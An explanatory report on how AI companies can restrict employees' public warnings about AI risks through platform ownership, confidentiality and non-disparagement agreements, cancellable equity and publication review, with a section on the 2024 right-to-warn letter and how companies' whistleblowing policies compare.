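# Platform ownership and the suppression of safety speech by AI employers

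## What changes when an AI employer also owns the platform?

Some companies that build advanced AI systems also own a large social network or share an owner with one. Their employees occasionally post warnings about their employer on these networks. Safety speech means statements by current or former staff about risks from their company's AI systems, or about how the company handles those risks. A company that owns the network has power over both the speaker's job and the place where they speak. Most known disputes were about the speaker's job, and how much owning the network adds to the employer's power is an open question.

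Two people who posted on X (formerly Twitter) illustrate the difference. Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, resigned in early 2025 after xAI told him to delete a post mentioning its unreleased model Grok 3 or lose his job, according to Futurism's *Poster's Paradise*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on X in September 2026 with a warning about unsafe development, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct.

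Anthropic could have dismissed Coxon, but only a separate company, X, could have taken the post down. In De Kraker's case, Musk controlled both the employer and the network, but the pressure came through the job. De Kraker's post also ranked models by how well they write code, so it was not safety speech.

### Who owns what in late 2026

X has changed corporate owners while remaining under Musk's control. According to Nolan (2026, *X-odus*), xAI and X merged in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then bought xAI in February 2026. Constantin (2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*) reported that the business took the name SpaceXAI on 6 July, and that in October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI but gave no date. "xAI" is still the most convenient name, since the business used it during its best-known disputes with staff.

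SpaceX counts X, the Grok models and its computing centres as a single AI segment in its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market listing, and describes X as a "foundational distribution and data engine" for the rest. Grok and X together had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, about 117 million of whom used Grok's AI features. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before the listing through a class of shares with extra votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, still lists two classes of shares in October. SpaceX also discloses there that it is evaluating a combination with Tesla, which would mean that Tesla's AI staff, like xAI's, worked for the owner of X.

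Other AI employers own platforms too, several of them far larger than X.

| AI employer | Large public platforms under the same ownership |
| --- | --- |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | X |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, Threads, WhatsApp |
| Google | YouTube |
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, GitHub |
| ByteDance | Douyin, Toutiao, TikTok (a minority stake in the US venture) |
| Tencent | WeChat, QQ |
| OpenAI | None, though it owns a talk show |
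| Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | None |

Platforms differ in how they could affect a warning. Storyboard18's *OpenAI explores biometric based social network to tackle bot problem* notes that Instagram reported 3 billion monthly users, but AI researchers usually argue about their work on X instead. Former staff explain themselves in long interviews on YouTube, people tell colleagues on LinkedIn that they have left a job, and GitHub hosts code and research material. The companies also differ in who controls them. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Google's parent company, while nobody has a majority at Microsoft. In China, ByteDance and Tencent have to carry out the state's censorship orders, so when a post about AI vanishes from WeChat, an outsider can seldom tell whether Tencent or the government wanted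 it gone.

OpenAI is the doubtful entry in the table. It used to run Sora, an app with a feed of AI-made videos, but Michigan Public (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had shut it down. The same month, OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show. OpenAI (2026) promised that the hosts would keep choosing their guests and making their own editorial decisions, and it placed the show in its Strategy organisation, under the executive Chris Lehane. Owning the show could give OpenAI influence over who gets invited, but it gives the company no power over what an employee posts. TBPN reaches its audience through X, YouTube and LinkedIn, which all belong to OpenAI's competitors.

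OpenAI has also worked on a social network that would use face or iris scans to keep out bots. OECD's *OpenAI Plans Biometric AI Social Network to Combat Bots, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) described the project as being at an early stage in January 2026. According to Storyboard18, Forbes's sources cautioned that it could still change significantly, and there was no confirmed launch date. Meanwhile, ChatGPT has become slightly more like a social network. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) announced that the company was opening ChatGPT, with its 1.2 billion weekly users, as a "shared surface" for people and AI agents. People work together there but do not address the public, so it is not yet a place where anyone would publish a warning.

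For staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, then, X is a rival-owned channel, meaning a platform that belongs to a competitor of their employer. For xAI staff it is an employer-owned channel. The owner of X has conflicting interests in complaints about Anthropic. Anthropic is a competitor, and Musk has criticised its chatbot Claude in public, but it is also one of SpaceX's largest customers. It has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), which drew on Anthropic's filings with the securities regulator. A scandal that damaged Anthropic would therefore benefit X's owner as a competitor but cost it money as a supplier. It is hard to predict which interest would prevail, and the answer may not matter, since Coxon's post reached the national press.

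### What an employer can do, and what a platform owner can do

In every US state except Montana, employment is at will by default, which means either side may end the job at any time and the employer needs no reason. A contract can replace this rule, and various statutes forbid firing someone for particular reasons, such as race. An engineer whom a company fires over a post therefore has no claim merely because the firing was unfair, and has to find a law that protects that post.

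Short of dismissal, the employer can reprimand people or move them off a project. It can sue anyone who breaks a confidentiality agreement by revealing information that the employer defines as secret. It can also apply financial pressure, because AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares that staff earn in instalments over several years, and a dismissed researcher usually loses the shares not yet earned. At a private company, even fully earned shares are hard to sell without the company's cooperation. SpaceX staff depend less on that cooperation now that the company trades on Nasdaq.

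A platform owner has a different set of powers:

- It can remove a post or suspend the account behind it.
- It can downrank a post, which means showing it to fewer people without removing it.
- It can limit links, for instance by hiding posts that lead to a critical article elsewhere.
- It can see account data, such as the email address, the phone number and the places from which someone logs in.

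Access to account data matters most to people who post under a pseudonym. An ordinary employer that wants to know which of its engineers runs an anonymous account has to guess or go to court. An employer that owns the platform may already have records that identify the engineer. Privacy law and company policy restrict such a search, but they do not make it technically difficult.

X's terms of service resemble at-will employment. Besides listing specific grounds, X reserves the right to close an account "for any other reason or no reason at our convenience", according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas also records a separate version for users in the European Union and the United Kingdom, which ties suspension to listed reasons such as a breach of X's rules. Under the terms dated 9 October 2026, it reports, users who think X closed their account in error can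 appeal to X. An xAI engineer in California therefore has both a job and an account that companies under the same control can end without giving a reason. A colleague in Paris has more protection for both, because X's European terms list the reasons for suspension and French law requires a real and serious cause for dismissal.

An employer and a platform owner also have power over different people. An employer can dismiss only its current staff. After they leave, it can still use contracts and perhaps unsold shares to influence them, but that influence weakens with time. A platform owner's power over accounts doesn't depend on employment, so it extends to former staff, rivals' staff, and the journalists who quote them. If owning a platform adds anything to an employer's power, the effect is likely to appear among former employees, because the employer's other powers over them are weaker.

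The third place where staff speak is inside the company, where they raise worries about a model on Slack, by email or in group chats long before anyone considers going public. Salesforce owns Slack, but the employer runs its own workspace. It decides who may join a channel and how long messages are kept, and in some circumstances it can export private messages. Managers may also be in the chat themselves. Musk reportedly renamed a group chat of SpaceX's AI engineers "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). The incident was minor and concerned the company's competitiveness, but an engineer who complains in that chat knows that Musk may read it.

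xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI can all monitor and close their internal channels and dismiss employees. An employer that owns the platform where its employees post can also act on their public posts.

### Why the First Amendment does not help

The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, and the courts have extended the ban to state and local government, but it does not bind private companies. A company that deletes a post or dismisses an employee over one therefore almost never violates the Constitution, although Americans often describe such acts as violations of free speech. Under a line of cases that began with *Pickering v. Board of Education* in 1968, a scientist at a government laboratory who speaks as a citizen on a matter of public concern has some constitutional protection against dismissal, but a scientist at Anthropic or xAI has no such protection against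 the company.

The courts have treated private platforms the same way. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), which concerned a private operator of public-access television channels in New York, the Supreme Court held that a company does not become an arm of the state merely by hosting other people's speech. In 2020, a federal appeals court applied that reasoning to YouTube, which the conservative media organisation PragerU had sued for limiting its videos. The court rejected PragerU's argument that YouTube had become so large that it was in effect a public square.

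The Constitution makes it harder to protect safety speech by statute from a platform owner than from an employer. The United States has many laws that forbid employers to fire people for certain warnings, but a law that forbade a platform to downrank the same warnings would run into the platform's own right to free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards, and that the First Amendment protects this expression from government interference. The majority left open how far this protection extends to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

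### Means and motive

People who worry about platform ownership tend to run together two claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that ownership gives an AI company an additional way to suppress safety speech. Evidence for this would be posts that a platform removed or downranked because its owner's staff had written them. There are reasons to expect few such posts. The threat of dismissal is usually stronger and requires no tampering with the network. An author can put a deleted post on another site within minutes, and the deletion then becomes news. SpaceX also describes X in its prospectus as a "free speech platform", so visibly censoring its own engineers would be embarrassing. These reasons apply much less to downranking, which the author may never notice.

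The other claim is that ownership gives staff a reason to keep quiet, even if the company never interferes with a post. This would be a chilling effect, in which people who haven't been punished stay silent because they fear they will be. Events at xAI in early 2026 look at first like an example. Half of the twelve founders had left by February. One of them, Jimmy Ba, had led research and safety efforts, and he thanked Musk in a farewell post on X, as Nolan reported. Tony Wu, who left the same week, also spoke well of the company, according to Curry (2026), in *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*. Meanwhile, two former employees anonymously described to The Verge disillusionment over the lack of safety standards. One of them said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", and The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* repeated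 the remark.

The praise appeared on X under people's own names, while the criticism went to the press anonymously. That is consistent with a chilling effect, but it does not show that Musk's ownership of X caused it. Ba and Wu may have meant what they wrote, and people who leave any company tend to be polite about it, particularly when they still own its shares. If anything, the critics' anonymity is evidence against the platform being the cause. Musk does not own The Verge, so someone who feared only X could have spoken to its reporters by name. The two critics did not, which suggests that they feared for their contracts, their shares or their next job. An xAI employee who criticises the company openly elsewhere but holds back on X would be better evidence that ownership of the platform matters.

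## What do AI employers' contracts and social media rules forbid?

Staff who fear for their contracts or shares are usually thinking of particular documents. An AI researcher signs some before starting work, accepts others with the staff handbook, and may receive another on the last day.

| Instrument | Who agrees to it, and when | What it covers | How the company enforces it | After the job ends |
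| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidentiality agreement | Generally all staff, on joining | Information that the company defines as secret | Dismissal, lawsuit, court order | Continues, often with no end date |
| Non-disparagement agreement | Some staff, usually on leaving | Criticism, even if it is true and the facts are public | Lawsuit, loss of severance pay or shares | Continues, sometimes for life |
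| Social media policy | All staff, through the handbook | Posts that reveal secrets or seem to speak for the company | Reprimand or dismissal | Lapses |
| Review before publication | Researchers, for each paper or talk | Work that they want to publish | Delay or refusal, and discipline for anyone who goes ahead | Lapses, though the duty of confidentiality remains |
| Equity that the company can cancel | Staff who receive shares, on accepting them | Whatever conduct the share plan lists | Cancelling shares, buying them back or blocking their sale | Continues until the holder can sell freely |

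### Confidentiality agreements

xAI's standard confidentiality agreement became public when the company sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, whom it accused of copying its files before leaving for OpenAI. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), every employee has to sign the agreement as a condition of employment. It defines confidential information as "any and all confidential knowledge, data or information" belonging to xAI. The examples include ideas and know-how, as well as a catch-all: "any other non-public information that a competitor of Company could use" to xAI's disadvantage. The duty applies "during and after" employment. Staff may publish confidential information only if their work requires it or an officer of the company expressly agrees.

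A definition this broad can cover an opinion based on public facts. De Kraker posted a personal ranking of AI models that listed xAI's next model as "Grok 3 - TBD". Windows Central reported that xAI told him this entry was confidential, although Musk had repeatedly mentioned Grok 3 in public. xAI's best argument would have been that readers treat an insider's opinion as a leak. If an xAI engineer ranks Grok below a competitor's model, people may conclude that the engineer has seen the unreleased version and was not impressed, and a competitor could use that information. The same reasoning would apply to an engineer who compared two companies' published safety reports and concluded that xAI tests its models less thoroughly. A court might well reject this argument, but De Kraker's case never reached one because xAI did not need to prove a breach to dismiss him.

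In its complaint against Li, xAI also claims that trade secrets protect "nearly all" of its developments, including its tuning methods and its system prompts, the standing instructions that shape how Grok answers. A warning about Grok would probably have to discuss one or the other. But xAI had started publishing Grok's system prompts three months before the complaint, after the chatbot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

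xAI can act quickly if someone breaks the agreement. Staff agree in advance that any violation causes "immediate and irreparable injury", and that the company may seek a court order without posting a bond, the deposit that normally protects the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. xAI sued Li on 28 August 2025, and Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted a temporary order five days later. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to surrender personal devices and accounts for examination. Until xAI confirmed that its information was gone, the order also barred Li from discussing generative AI with any employee or customer of OpenAI or another competitor, a ban that, read literally, covered anyone who paid for ChatGPT.

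The case concerned files rather than criticism, and xAI told the court that Li had admitted taking them, so it is weak evidence that a judge would silence someone who had only expressed an opinion. But staff may fear even a lawsuit they would eventually win. In December 2022, Fortune (2022) reported that Musk had threatened to sue Twitter employees who leaked information.

xAI can also require people who leave to certify that they have returned every company document. They agree to let the company check personal devices on which they kept confidential information. This is a sensible precaution against theft, but it leaves a potential whistleblower without proof. Someone who has kept an alarming test result has to give it back or sign a false statement.

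OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows staff to report to any government authority without first notifying the company, but it lists "media leaks" as misconduct. The safety concerns that OpenAI encourages staff to raise include gaps in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and weak protection against misuse. Either is hard to describe in useful detail without revealing something confidential. An employee could therefore send a set of facts to California's attorney general with the company's permission and commit misconduct by posting the same facts on X. When it published the policy, OpenAI (2026) argued that raising concerns is different from revealing trade secrets, and that national security is a reason to keep prohibiting current and former staff from revealing them. An appendix for staff in the European Union acknowledges that the law there may protect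 a disclosure to the media in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

A company can also limit how much its staff know. Anthropic used to promise all employees with regular clearance the unredacted versions of its risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Since July 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has guaranteed the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, while the others receive one with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because it was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, but fewer people can now tell whether the public version leaves out something important.

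### Non-disparagement agreements

In theory, a confidentiality agreement still lets people criticise their employer using public information, but a non-disparagement agreement forbids that too. Companies usually ask for a non-disparagement agreement when someone leaves, and offer severance pay in return.

Musk's companies have relied on such agreements more than once. Twitter warned people it had laid off that it might sue them for disparagement, according to Above the Law's *Free Speech Absolutist Elon Musk Reminds People He Laid Off*. In March 2024, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the main US law on collective action by employees, filed a complaint against SpaceX, then a separate company from xAI. The complaint alleged that SpaceX had forced workers to sign illegal confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements to get severance pay (Morris, 2024).

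Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked for the promise much earlier, as a condition of employment. In November 2026, The Washington Post reported that staff in London were protesting against a lifelong ban on criticising the company, which many of them had signed. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that they want the clauses removed because the clauses could silence warnings about AI. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports Google's reply that it does not enforce the ban against former staff and that its contracts for new staff are different.

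Google's answer gives little protection to current employees who joined under the old terms. Former employees have to trust a statement that Google could withdraw, because the contracts they signed still contain the ban. Google's ownership of YouTube is irrelevant to this dispute, since the clause would apply equally to an interview on any other site.

Anthropic used to include non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It began removing them in June 2024 and told former staff that it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic now promises that any such clause "will not preclude raising safety concerns", and that people may disclose that the clause exists. The promise doesn't loosen confidentiality agreements, and the board can approve changes to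 the policy. Even so, the promise would cover much of what Coxon wrote when resigning.

### Social media policies

Companies set their social media policies without negotiating them with staff, can rewrite them at any time, and enforce them through discipline rather than in court. Google's public code of conduct bars staff from posting confidential information or appearing to speak for Google without authorisation. Meta's and Microsoft's public codes of conduct also restrict who may speak for the company. Rules like these leave room for posts that criticise the employer if they are clearly personal opinion and contain nothing confidential, so in practice the definition of "confidential" determines how much an employee may post.

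xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published a social media policy for their staff. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* refers employees to internal handbooks for the details, but it does include a rule that could affect private conversations. OpenAI counts the unauthorised use of "alternative communication channels" as a security violation, and a manager could apply this to researchers who discuss their worries about a model in a group chat outside the company's systems.

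As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published a policy on how employees can report wrongdoing, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. AIWI considered OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive in the industry, but warned that employees usually cannot enforce a company's internal promises in court. A promise not to retaliate may therefore offer little protection to someone whose contract allows dismissal at will.

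### Equity that a company can cancel

Staff normally expect to keep "vested" shares, meaning those they have already earned, but SpaceX reserved unusual powers over them when it was a private company. According to documents that TechCrunch described in March 2024, it could buy vested shares back within six months of someone's departure, and pay $0 per share if it had fired the person for cause. It could also ban people from its tender offers, the roughly twice-yearly events at which staff could sell shares. Grounds included "an act of dishonesty against the company" and breaking a written company policy. If that policy covered social media, a post could in principle have left someone unable to sell their shares for years.

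One former employee told TechCrunch that the terms "keep everyone under their control, even if they have left the company". SpaceX did not respond to requests for comment. A ban from tender offers would matter far less now that SpaceX is listed on the stock market.

xAI also had a say in when staff could turn shares into cash. It arranged buyers for about $7 million of Li's shares in the summer of 2025, and xAI told the court that it had arranged the later sale partly because it wanted to keep him. A company that can grant such a favour can also refuse it to a critic without breaking any contract.

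### The OpenAI exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI tied silence to equity more directly. Its equity papers required departing staff to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested equity, which OpenAI called units. A general release is normally just a waiver of legal claims, so someone who read these papers on joining had little reason to worry. But the document staff received on leaving also banned them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging the ban, as Piper (2024) revealed on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*.

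OpenAI gave some people only seven days to sign. When one of them asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity", according to emails that Vox reviewed. Another former employee refused the first version and found a lawyer. OpenAI then sent papers with a different threat. If he didn't sign, he would keep his units but could not take part in future tender offers. OpenAI's shares did not trade on any exchange, so he might have had no way to sell his units.

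Most people signed the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left without signing and said publicly that he had given up his equity to do so. His account and the agreement, which Piper had seen, made the arrangement public. The day after the article appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision.

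Former employees then gave Vox more documents, which cast doubt on the second part of that apology. In April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds staff equity, which contained the clauses on cancelling units and blocking sales. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter with the 60-day condition. In a leaked message to staff, Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and wrote that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox found the same threat in several documents and in emails to people who were leaving, which makes it less likely that the executives missed it, though executives do sign papers they haven't read closely.

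OpenAI reversed the policy within a week of the first article. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, and wrote to former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Quartz reported that it also released former staff from existing non-disparagement clauses, except mutual ones, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the person. Senior people are the most likely to negotiate a mutual clause, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed former staff silent.

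Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that "a majority" of past employees had been released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which compiled a list of former staff, estimated that more than 500 people may have signed the clauses, and found only five who had publicly reported their release. That count is a poor measure of how many were still silent, because someone with no complaint has little reason to announce a release. The confidentiality agreements remained in force for everyone. Whistleblowers also complained to the US securities regulator about OpenAI's agreements, and US senator Grassley (2024) raised the matter with Altman that August.

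To illustrate how much pressure the terms could exert, suppose a researcher with a $300,000 salary received units worth $2.4 million, vesting evenly over four years, and resigned on 1 April 2024 after three years.

- The researcher had vested $1.8 million. The other $600,000 was lost in any case, as it would be at most companies.
- A seven-day offer would have expired on 8 April, and the 60 days would have run out on 31 May.
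- Refusing to sign put the entire $1.8 million at risk, the equivalent of six years' salary.
- Under the later threat, the researcher would still have had $1.8 million on paper but might not have been able to sell any of it.

OpenAI's main defence was that it had never carried out the threat, but departing employees could not count on that in advance. If the researcher saw only a 20% chance that OpenAI would cancel the units, the expected cost of refusing would still have been $360,000. The potential loss could also grow with the company. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $80 billion in early 2024 to $500 billion in a sale of staff shares in October 2025. If the researcher's units had kept pace, they would have been worth about $11 million. The example is close to a real case, since The New York Times put Kokotajlo's equity at about $1.7 million.

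### Review before publication

Researchers often prefer to describe a risk in a paper, and AI companies usually require them to get approval before publishing. Reviewers can catch mistakes, protect trade secrets and hold back details that would help someone build a weapon. They can also block a paper because it would embarrass the company, and outsiders seldom learn that it existed.

Seven current and former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the company had made it harder for them to publish their work. It had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. Some former staff said DeepMind was especially reluctant to publish work that helped competitors or made its Gemini models look worse than others. One said the company had blocked a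 paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security flaws, and said it gives the affected company time to fix them before publication. DeepMind said its new rules preserved researchers' ability to publish.

Much of this looks like ordinary commercial secrecy. An embargo on a new training method is weak evidence that anyone is hiding a danger. The reluctance to publish unfavourable comparisons is more troubling, because regulators and customers would want to compare how safely different models behave.

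Kokotajlo described similar pressure at OpenAI, telling Fortune in August 2024 that people who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks, had faced a chilling effect. He said the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

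The economist Tom Cunningham made a related complaint when he left OpenAI in 2025. According to a WIRED report that December, he told colleagues in a parting message that the economic research team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy, such as job losses. Kwon answered in an internal memo that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world also has to build solutions to the problems it raises. OpenAI said it had hired a chief economist and broadened its economic research.

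Cunningham and Kokotajlo had both left OpenAI before their accounts appeared, and neither account gives an example of OpenAI suppressing a finished paper about a serious danger. But Kwon's memo is consistent with OpenAI publishing less bad news. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind publishes how many papers it rejects and why, which would help to settle the matter.

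## What did the 2024 right-to-warn letter ask for, and what followed?

Eighteen days after Piper revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler organised it, and Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

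The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders don't, such as what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with anyone else. The companies had financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories doubted that special corporate structures would change that. Until governments could oversee the companies effectively, they wrote, staff were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". But broad confidentiality agreements let staff raise their concerns only with the companies themselves. Whistleblower laws helped little, because they mostly protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

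The letter called on AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not use agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with financial benefits that staff have already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff take concerns about its technology to the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
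4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Under the letter's promise about confidential information, staff should never reveal more than necessary, and they should try a company's anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. Until then, they should "retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

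William Saunders, a signatory who had worked at OpenAI, explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* which information each principle covers. He wrote that the ban on non-disparagement agreements protects opinions and public facts. The principle of a culture of open criticism would go further, letting staff reveal confidential facts that are not trade secrets. For example, an employee could report that managers say internally they don't care whether their system makes fair decisions, without helping a competitor copy the system. The last-resort principle covers any confidential information related to a concern.

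### Who signed

| Employer | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, current | None | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | Neel Nanda (formerly Anthropic) | None |
| Google DeepMind, former | Ramana Kumar | None |

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Bengio and Hinton pioneered the neural networks behind modern AI, and Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

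All four current OpenAI employees withheld their names, as one would expect if they feared retaliation. Only Nanda signed by name while working at one of the companies, and he wrote on X that he had nothing in particular to warn about.

No signatory listed xAI or Meta as a current or former employer. This is weak evidence about either company, because the letter grew out of a dispute at OpenAI and its organisers mostly recruited people they could reach. xAI was also little more than a year old.

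The signatories treated contracts and retaliation as the obstacles, and assumed that anyone free of both could reach the public. That was reasonable for people from OpenAI. Kokotajlo had disclosed the loss of his equity on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and AIWI reports that the news then went viral on X. Musk owned X and a competitor of OpenAI, so he had no obvious reason to hide it. But even if xAI gave up every restrictive contract, X could still downrank posts from a critic at xAI, although that would plainly violate the spirit of the letter.

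### The argument over last-resort disclosures

Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected on X to the last-resort principle. He argued that it would let safety staff disclose confidential information at their own discretion, and that leaks from a leading AI company could themselves be dangerous. He also argued that it would destroy trust in safety staff. If any of them might later go public, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and they would lose the influence that makes them useful.

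Hilton, also writing on X, argued for the letter on the grounds that the public has no good way to check whether AI companies keep their safety promises, and that an employee who discovers a broken promise can only raise it with the company that broke it or risk retaliation by going public. On this view, the public's lack of reason to trust the company was a larger problem than trust among colleagues, which was Achiam's concern.

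Saunders addressed discretion more directly by giving examples of good and bad conduct. In the good example, an employee named Eve reports a concern anonymously and waits 30 days for the answer that company policy promises. When none comes, she talks to a reporter and reveals as little confidential information as she can. In the bad example, she skips the anonymous process and posts a "Twitter rant" that includes intellectual property.

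These examples answer Achiam's objection where a company has an adequate process, but the letter doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. The process must be verifiably anonymous and reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and no leading AI company has clearly met that standard. Under the letter's terms, staff would therefore still be free to disclose confidential information publicly, and Achiam's objection still applies because each of them would have to judge alone what to reveal. The letter's principle on open criticism protects trade secrets, but the letter doesn't explicitly exclude them from last-resort disclosures, where a mistake would do the most damage.

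An independent organisation could solve much of the problem. Saunders suggested that it might announce, without publishing the details, that it had received several confidential concerns about an issue and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. One employee would then no longer have to decide alone whether to go public.

Achiam's prediction about trust is harder to test. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic, according to AIWI. Signing the letter evidently didn't make them unemployable in AI safety. But signing a letter is much milder than publishing an employer's secrets, so their careers are weak evidence of what would happen to someone who published them.

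The letter arguably also asks too much of staff by sending them through official channels first. AIWI cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that internal reports are riskier, because most people start by reporting internally and would make up most of the cases even if the risk were no higher. Still, the figure is a good reason to insist on anonymity.

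Some journalists focused less on the procedure than on the lack of an immediate danger. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic to people who warn about problems early, but found the argument for AI safety tedious when the harms of language models had been "funnier than they have been terrifying". That was a fair description in June 2024, but it no longer fits. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) described a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies, and an Anthropic model that had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

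### What the companies have done since

OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to its new Safety and Security Committee and to its Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting line it had opened in April 2024. Google did not respond to journalists' questions.

In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. The article also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did endorse one such law, California's SB 53, in September 2025.

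The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rates the companies' whistleblowing policies. Its July 2026 index scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, mostly taken from international whistleblowing standards. It gives a zero where it finds no information. Russell, who endorsed the letter, sits on the panel that grades the companies overall, but the institute scores the policies itself.

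The table compares the companies against the four principles, using the companies' own documents and the institute's findings. The last column gives the institute's average score.

| Company | No bans on criticism | Anonymous reporting | Open criticism in public | No retaliation for last-resort disclosures | Policy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Mostly: safety concerns are exempt | Partly: public policy covers only its scaling policy | Partly: opinions but not confidential facts | No promise | 5.7 |
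| Google DeepMind | Partly: older contracts keep the ban | Partly: no sign of two-way anonymity | Unclear | Yes, by its own account | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Mostly: mutual agreements remain | Partly: the company runs the process | Partly: opinions but not "media leaks" | Only where EU law requires it | 5.4 |
| Meta | No: it enforces a ban | Partly: AI procedure in development | No promise | No promise | 4.7 |
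| xAI | No promise | Little evidence | No promise | No promise | 1.0 |

The companies have made the most progress on non-disparagement agreements. The institute gave Google 9 out of 10 for stating that such agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. Yet the older contracts of DeepMind staff in London still contain the lifelong ban on criticising the company. A contract can exempt formal whistleblowing and still forbid an ordinary critical post, which is the kind of speech that the letter's first principle was meant to protect.

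OpenAI (2026) promises in its *Raising Concerns Policy* that it cannot use metadata to identify someone who reports anonymously through the Integrity Line, and that it can exchange messages with that person. The institute still gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, which looks like a mistake. Full marks would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, so the order of the top three means little.

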